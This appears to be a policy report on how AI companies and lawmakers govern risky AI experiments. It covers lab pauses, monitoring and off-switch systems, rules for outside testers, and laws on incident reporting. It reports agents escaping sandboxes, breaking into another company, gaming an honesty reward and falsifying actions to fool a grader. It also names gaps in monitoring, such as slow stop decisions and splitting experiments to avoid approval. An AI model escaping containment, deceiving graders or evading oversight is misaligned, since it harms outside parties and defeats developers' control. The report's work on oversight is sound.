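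Near misses with AI often leave no official record. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but did not record it as an incident, because no rule required them to. August found out only because the university had volunteered for an audit, and wants legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

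A reporting rule can discourage people from looking for problems if every report stops their work. The pathogen policy partly deals with this by letting the review body audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous. At that rate, a laboratory that made four false statements would have about a 68% chance of being audited at least once. Similar audits of AI companies would be useful only if the auditors could see the records of training runs and internal tests, where the 2026 incidents began.

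## Containment, monitoring and stopping rules inside AI companies

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether an experiment may start, continue or resume after something goes wrong. The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt several kinds of work and publish much more detailed rules for restarting it.

### What the companies paused

The table lists the main pauses. The details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), and the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

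| Company | Dates | What stopped | What the company did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From July 2026 | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Checked each kind of work separately |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Tightened its research environments and extended monitoring |
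| OpenAI | September 20–October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Investigated the cause and added two independent barriers |
| Anthropic | From July 23 | Hacking evaluations | Added real-time blocking, and set conditions for outside testers |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in summer | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Added real-time blocking; some tasks still had to wait for a person to review them |
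| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Planned to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights |

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it studied the models' behaviour in smaller runs. It had restarted the large run by the end of the month, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises the promises OpenAI made when it restructured.

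When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments, it prioritized work on safety and alignment. That order is sensible, but experiments done for safety purposes can still be dangerous, as the July hacking test, itself a safety evaluation, showed.

### Isolation, monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. It puts several barriers between the models and the internet, so that a single failure doesn't give them access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to search continually for ways through.

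In August OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. It also required monitoring of all tool use by Astra, which was then unreleased. Automated detectors check everything the model generates and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI reviewers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November the company was monitoring all use of frontier models in research, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

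OpenAI's monitoring system is supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it has probably found a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together the two limits allow about an hour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took nearly 13 hours to get from one server to administrator access, so a pause within an hour would have prevented most of the damage.

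The August rule rightly puts the burden of proof on staff who want to let a run continue. Under that rule, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the June run continue.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI halts the work immediately if nobody can clear the alert in time. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, since it says only that the teams are "expected to pause the activity". People still have to act, and the research team that helps decide may badly want its run to finish.

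On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training to use search found a flaw in the network's settings and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. An agent reaching the internet should surely trigger the most serious kind of alert, and if this one did, the teams far exceeded their 30-minute limit. Detection was much faster than in the summer, when agents were online for weeks, and most of the delay now came from deciding to stop the job.

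OpenAI has since partly automated that decision. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during research, the system pages the security team and stops the job. Some of these stops will be false alarms, but restarting a job stopped by mistake is usually easier than dealing with a break-in at another company.

### A central off switch

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November, for tracking and stopping all of the company's research with models. Once a person or monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room cuts off the model's output to the job within 35 seconds by refusing the job's next request to the model. This works even if the job's own software includes no way to stop it.

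If OpenAI's Control Room system fails or someone tampers with it, the models stop by default. This protection covers all of the company's frontier research, and OpenAI is extending it to other research, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

This is a much better design than the shutdown script in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, which the models could rewrite or block. It should also help with the problem OpenAI had in July, when staff overlooked one version of the model they were shutting down. It is hard to be sure everything has stopped without a complete list of what is running.

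But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop, so they make little difference if the decision takes two and a half hours. Cutting off the model also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has installed an ordinary program on another company's server, that program may keep running without the model. And the switch works only on OpenAI's own computers, so it could not stop a copy of a model running elsewhere.

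### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release to the public. Each review covers the model and the safeguards around it. The most important safeguards differ between internal use and public release.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm. A model in research has not completed its safety training and may act on a scale that customers never see. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

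The move to staff use is in some ways the riskier step, although the public doesn't see it, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and some of the systems it runs on. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tends to get around restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the model behaves. It also checks how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Staff who use the company's coding agent normally have to keep a second system running that checks risky actions.

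Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results, and outsiders test the most capable models. The company also reviews the alerts from when staff were using the model.

These reviews fall short of the safety cases that OpenAI says it wants. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings surprises. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. Including incidents is a good idea, because a reviewer who had to read about earlier escapes would almost certainly have asked about the agents' message board before approving the restart on July 7.

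OpenAI's older rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework*, doesn't specify the safeguards it requires for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, because OpenAI had planned to update the document before any model reached that level. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach this level. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without first making the update, and so had to improvise.

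OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's and the European Union's rules. It covers released models and, "in some cases", models used internally, so much of the July test may have fallen outside it. For models it covers, the framework allows development and internal use to continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI must record its reasons and the conditions under which they might stop being true.

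### Anthropic's checks on tasks and testers

Some of Anthropic's most useful pauses came before the incidents. In February 2026 the company noticed that a model in training was addressing comments to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. It threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier point. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than anyone could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty, including some that were broken or that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

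This kind of check addresses the problem sooner than a sandbox does. In Anthropic's earlier simulations, a model deliberately trained to cheat was more likely than ordinary models to attack other systems. Anthropic acknowledges that bad tasks are probably not the only cause of such behaviour, but a developer can find and remove them.

The checks were imperfect, partly because human reviewers dismissed automated monitors' flags on some faulty tasks as false positives. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on the same kind of human judgement, made under more time pressure.

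Anthropic restarted its hacking evaluations with a system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It searched its recent records and found no earlier escapes from its own sandboxes, but it found several badly configured sandboxes that models had exploited, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere.

The July incidents happened in environments that another company ran, so Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a list of practices:

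- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the tester has the model try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection. The model must stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions state what the agent may and may not do. They tell it not to use the internet, for example, instead of telling it that it has no internet access.
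- A monitor follows the agent in real time, and ends the run if the agent goes beyond what the instructions allow.

Every item on the list responds to something that went wrong in 2026. The fourth distinguishes between telling a model that it is offline and instructing it to stay offline. A model that has been told it is offline may treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise, as Claude did, while an instruction to stay offline still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

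A tester who needs internet access can ask for it, and Anthropic will then consider whether it and the tester can reliably detect and stop an agent that strays. These conditions work like a private licence, since an organisation that refuses them presumably doesn't get the model. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself, but no outside body sets its conditions or decides on exceptions, as Anthropic does for its testers.

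Google DeepMind and Meta have also published safety frameworks, and both have confirmed incidents. Neither appears to have published comparable rules on when an experiment must stop and who may restart it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for them. Such an assessment is useful for comparing what companies have promised, but it can't show whether staff keep those promises under pressure.

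### Delaying the next model

No incident prompted the pause that set Anthropic back most. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

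The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is probably this small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and everyone else's work continue in the meantime.

The estimate of two or three days comes from a model of AI progress, so readers shouldn't rely on it too heavily. The estimate also doesn't measure the benefit Anthropic said it wanted, time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But the estimate is a good reason to doubt that one company's pause slows the field much. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably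 an international agreement.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will, on a trial basis, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more capable). The wait gives staff time to find problems before the model helps build its successor. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but Anthropic took months to notice some of its own incidents, so the rule's effectiveness will depend on live monitoring and on how thoroughly staff search.

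### What agents may do without approval

All these rules assume that a person decides to run an experiment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as that becomes less true. The paper, from the AI safety group Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean that a company delegates its research to agents until no person directs, reviews or authorises it.

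They divide handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The handoff of the first is far along. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase in November 2026, and the share of research work Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People look at about 50 of those, which is roughly one in a million of all records. This can still be a reasonable system if the monitors pick the right 50, but it doesn't amount to human approval of what the agents do.

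People still make the big decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model, but they are under strong pressure to let agents make the smaller ones. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing those waits would make the agents up to five times as fast, if nothing else slowed them down.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to follow a common standard when they report on handoff, including how much computing power agents may use for their own experiments without human approval. This measure is promising because it replaces a vague question about who is in charge with a number that a company can record and an auditor can check. It would also show change over time. If the limit rose from $100 to $10,000 worth of computing power within a year, people would have handed over a good deal of authority,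 even if the company's written policy had not changed.

A limit on what each agent can spend without approval needs to be paired with a limit for all agents together. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. If each could spend $100 on an experiment without asking, together they could spend $3 million before anyone approved anything. An agent could also avoid the need for approval by splitting a large experiment into small ones or sharing it with other agents.

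An experiment's cost is also a poor guide to its danger. The trouble at OpenAI began with an agent trying to fill in a spreadsheet, which can't have needed much computing power. A sensible rule would combine a spending limit with a list of experiments that always need a person's approval, such as those involving hacking, an open internet connection or a change to the monitoring.

### The company as applicant and judge

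In each of these arrangements, the company that wants to run the experiment also decides whether it is safe enough. OpenAI's main internal check is the board committee that oversees its safety decisions. The committee has some power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee can keep up. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who doesn't also sit on the board of the company it supervises. Nobody outside knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the restart in July.

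Outsiders can check very little of this. They can see that a model came out late, but not whether a training run stopped, what evidence persuaded the company to restart it, or how many alerts staff dismissed. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, which is an improvement, but its own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting the same limit at Anthropic, whose safety reports run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

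The pauses are still some evidence of good faith, because they cost money and cause delays. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them "a good first step" in an interview with Fortune (2026), but he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Companies can reply that only they can act quickly enough, because they own the computers and understand the systems. On September 20, every hour mattered. A regulator that took 90 days, as the new American review body for pathogen research may, would be too slow to help during a break-in.

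That is a convincing argument for letting companies stop an experiment without asking anyone, but a weak one for letting them restart it alone, since a restart is rarely urgent. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days and its summer pause two weeks, so an outside reviewer with a one-week deadline could have examined the evidence both times and added no delay. Without a deadline, a company might hesitate to stop an experiment for fear of waiting months to restart it.

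The companies also support some limits on their independence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public testing and support independent assessments, and Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together. One reason is competition. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and it has proposed that all developers prove their safeguards at agreed thresholds. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

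## What existing law and proposed laws require before an experiment

No AI law required OpenAI to get permission for its July 2026 hacking test. Most AI rules focus on product releases, and a company can experiment for months without releasing anything. Whether a rule covers an experiment therefore depends on what triggers the rule, which might be training a model, testing it internally, letting staff use it or releasing it to the public.

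The table applies this test to the main laws and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What triggers it | Effect on the July 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Disputed: placing a model on the market, or starting to train it | Probably a duty to report afterwards; no prior approval |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Release and extensive internal use; certain incidents | No prior approval; state officials saw no duty to report |
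| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developing, releasing or operating a large model in New York | Not yet in force; would have registered the company, not approved the test |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Release and internal use; a yearly audit | Not yet in force; an auditor might have examined the test later |
| US executive order and export controls | In use since June 2026 | Release | None on the unreleased research model |
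| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Release | None on the unreleased research model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | A government decision that a model is dangerous | Possible, if the regulator had known about the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Work inside the company | Government evaluators could have been present |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | Operating a model | A duty to be able to stop the agents; no prior approval |
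| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Developing a model with banned traits | A ban, if the research model had those traits |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Training, and using a model to build its successor | Evaluators inside the company could have been present |
| August's three requirements | Proposal | Release, incidents and a regular audit | A report and an audit; no prior approval |

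### Whether the EU's rules cover a model in testing

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and it separately excludes models built solely for scientific research. The first exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so a company can't avoid the Act by labeling a public trial as research. But that phrase fits a planned trial better than an agent's accidental escape from a sandbox.

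The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a national authority supervises a company's trial of a new system under an agreed plan. The authority can suspend the trial if a serious risk can't be reduced, and the company remains liable for damage to third parties. A sandbox resembles a licence with ongoing inspection, except that companies choose whether to apply, so OpenAI didn't need to enter one to run the July test.

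Providers of the most powerful models have extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. The European Commission says these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with pretraining (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how the Act's enforcement powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as "product legislation", built around ideas such as placing something on the market.

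The two positions are easy to reconcile for a model that eventually goes on sale, because its provider's duties can cover the period from the first day of training. They conflict over a model that never goes on sale, because it is unclear whether those duties ever began. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Constantin (2026) therefore warned in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules might not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

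The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a product, so the EU has a much stronger claim. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. If the duty depends on whether a product took part, a company could avoid it by testing only unreleased models, which are usually its most capable.

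In August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, gained the power to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These powers are weaker over experiments than over products, because there is nothing to recall if only the company's staff have the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit suggested restricting models' internet access until the provider fixes the safety problems, which would deal with the experiment directly.

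### The report that OpenAI did not file

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

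In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public site for sharing software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

Whether OpenAI broke the law is less clear. Soares describes the report as required, while Euractiv adds that the Act doesn't fully explain how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI did file a report on another case, in which its agents spent two months on a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission wouldn't disclose when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report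 promptly.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), adds that the companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. An authority that can demand records is much better placed than one that waits for companies to volunteer them, but the office sent these requests three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

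### California: a duty to have a plan

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, shows that most of these duties concern plans and disclosures. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the decision to release a model or "use it extensively internally", as well as the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

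The company decides what its framework contains, so the state can enforce little on evaluations if the framework includes few commitments about them. OpenAI's framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", so it would be hard to show that the July test breached it.

A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn from a quarterly summary that a company runs dangerous tests, but it would arrive too late to affect most of those tests. OpenAI's agents took less than two weeks to get from the July 7 restart to the end of the attack.

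*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out such laws, explains that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to produce evidence that the government can check. This approach is reasonable if the government receives that evidence, which depends heavily on which incidents a company has to report.

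### Whether OpenAI had to report the July attack

Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, wrote that the laws of California, New York and Illinois would not have required the attack to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, were more cautious and wrote that it was "far from clear" whether reporting was required.

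The three states use the same four-part definition of a "critical safety incident." The first part covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights when this leads to death or injury. The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The third covers loss of control that causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face fits none of these three.

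The fourth branch applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's AI law excludes from its reporting requirement only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it. Arnold and Llerena also think the test arguably fell outside the exclusion, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the statute expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

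The evidence of deception became stronger after most of these opinions appeared. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified some of their own actions, generally to fool an automatic grader. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents did not get around any monitoring, because the grader they tried to fool did not exist. But that reply would not settle the matter, because the agents also broke through real network controls.

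Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The July agents did both on a small scale. Bailey's flat statement is therefore too strong a reading of the text, although it matches how California has applied the law so far.

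OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the attack one day after it made the connection, so the disclosure deadlines would have made no difference in July. They could have mattered in May if the laws had covered any unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's staff noticed such access around May 26, so New York's 72-hour limit would have expired around May 29 and California's 15-day limit around June 10, both well before the attack.

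A report would also have contained very little. California's form requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know to respond, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings, and when the company planned to restart. The last two would have been the most useful to know on July 7.

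### How the definition became so narrow

SB 53 originally defined incidents more broadly, but amendments in 2025 limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The statute's opening findings also describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly about products.

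In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the July attack. That is plausible, but a way to shut models down would not have helped OpenAI discover that its agents were inside another company's systems.

Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The law requires no such review of its definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to correct that definition itself. The text therefore only partly supports a Newsom spokesperson's defense of SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated".

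Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever would most improve officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard, even if nobody was hurt. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice at once and the details after containing the problem. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports of less serious events. They want regulators to have the power to investigate because nobody can list every useful question in advance.

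A broad duty to report incidents could overwhelm the people who receive the reports. August writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. If each report took one analyst an hour, an office of ten analysts would need about six months to read 10,000 of them. Officials would need a strict rule for urgent cases, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its approved environment, and periodic summaries for the rest.

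### What New York and Illinois add

Of the state laws, New York's RAISE Act comes closest to regulating development itself. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced in January, forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

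This requirement is a registration rather than a licence, because the regulator has no grounds to refuse a complete filing. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about the model or the experiments the company plans. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue above $500 million.

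The act's rule-making power may turn out to be more important. It lets the new office within New York's financial regulator consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to report sandbox escapes without new legislation. California has no equivalent power over ordinary incident reports.

The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to state officials, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The House passed the law by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

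An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own framework can discover a broken promise, but has less basis for objecting to a dangerous practice that the framework never mentions. The audits also do not begin until January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of any covered company's yearly revenue.

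### A federal licence in practice

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which let the government forbid the transfer of sensitive technology abroad without its approval. Anthropic returned the models to the market on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licence in practice.

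The episode shows that a government can quickly hold back a model when it wants to. But companies need to know what evidence will satisfy the government, and outsiders whether it treats companies equally. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A published licence would be more demanding on paper and probably fairer.

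The arrangement also applies before a model's release, which is the wrong point for overseeing experiments. The officials who asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 had no comparable process for the research model that ran most of the agents in July. A review before release could encourage a company to keep its strongest models in-house for longer, where fewer outsiders can examine them.

### Proposals before Congress

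Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals to regulate the most advanced models. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it would license products rather than experiments. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its power to block a model might extend to one in testing, but the regulator would first have to know about it.

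The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to experiments, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked why the hacking test was continuing after agents had broken the rules of their environment. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and companies would have replaced today's models several times by then.

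Liability, unlike a licence, can deter carelessness in experiments that the law doesn't list. But it is hard to apply under existing rules. Gori points out that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left the company's control against the company's will. If an agent escaped a sandbox, a court would have to decide whether the escape excuses the company or is the failure it should pay for.

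The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July after the Hugging Face attack, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models (news report reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A well-tested switch would not have helped before OpenAI knew about the attack, but it might have shortened the nine days the company then took to find and stop the last version of the model.

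The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason argued in a November 2026 headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The list of traits matters more than the word "superintelligence", because a company can tell whether its model has a listed trait long before anyone agrees that it is superintelligent. If the list is broad, the ban would also stop much of the research into controlling such systems.

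### Proposals from inside and outside the industry

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. August describes this as a request for a mechanism that could make a pause possible later, which is more accurate than Mission Local's description of it as a call for a slowdown. The letter doesn't propose conditions for particular experiments.

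Amodei's more specific plan of November 2026 includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. It would also have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is one of the few proposals triggered by internal use. Evaluators inside the company might have prevented the July attack, but the wait would not have, because the agents escaped from a test.

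August would require companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by fixed legal deadlines, and accept independent audits of test environments as well as released products. Registration before deployment would not have covered the July research model. The audits are the stronger idea, since they could have uncovered the message board and the faulty package service. August's essay presents these requirements as a way to govern the race without asking anyone to slow down. That may be too optimistic for experiments, because an auditor who finds an open route to the internet should be able to stop the work until someone closes it.

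Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view. OpenAI itself asked California in August to require monitoring during training and evaluation. There is now fairly wide agreement that regulation should begin before release, but not on whether officials should only be told about an experiment or be able to refuse to allow it.

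### How a licence for experiments would work

None of these laws and bills contains a full licence for experiments, but together with the companies' own rules they contain most of the parts of one. The design below applies those parts to a test like OpenAI's.

Existing thresholds would work badly for experiments because they are based on revenue and training computation, which identify large companies rather than dangerous experiments. They would exempt a small firm that gives a downloaded model a hacking task and an internet connection, because the firm hasn't trained anything. A better threshold would depend on both what the model can do and what the experimenter plans to do with it. Experiments that should always need a person's approval inside a company, such as hacking tests without safety filters, could also need an individual licence from the regulator.

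That rule would still have missed the spreadsheet task in May, so ordinary training needs a lighter general licence that covers a whole programme. The company would not apply for each run but would have to monitor every run and report any escape. An escape would move the work into the stricter category.

An applicant for an individual licence would have to identify the exact model, its instructions and tools, the number of agents, the test environment and the people with authority to stop the run. It would also have to disclose earlier incidents in the same environment. Under this rule, OpenAI's application on July 7 would have had to mention the message board, and the company would have had to learn of it from its own staff.

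The applicant could gather evidence using the practices that Anthropic now asks of outside testers, such as a supervised escape attempt. The applicant would also demonstrate that the off switch stops every agent. These tests wouldn't prove that the agents can't escape, but they would give the regulator more reliable evidence than the applicant's opinion.

Licence conditions would then limit the damage if the evidence proved wrong. The regulator might allow 20 agents at first instead of thousands, set an end date and require someone to watch the run. It should base the most important condition on network records, because staff can disagree about whether an agent's behaviour is worrying. For example, the licence could lapse automatically if an agent contacts a computer that isn't on an approved list.

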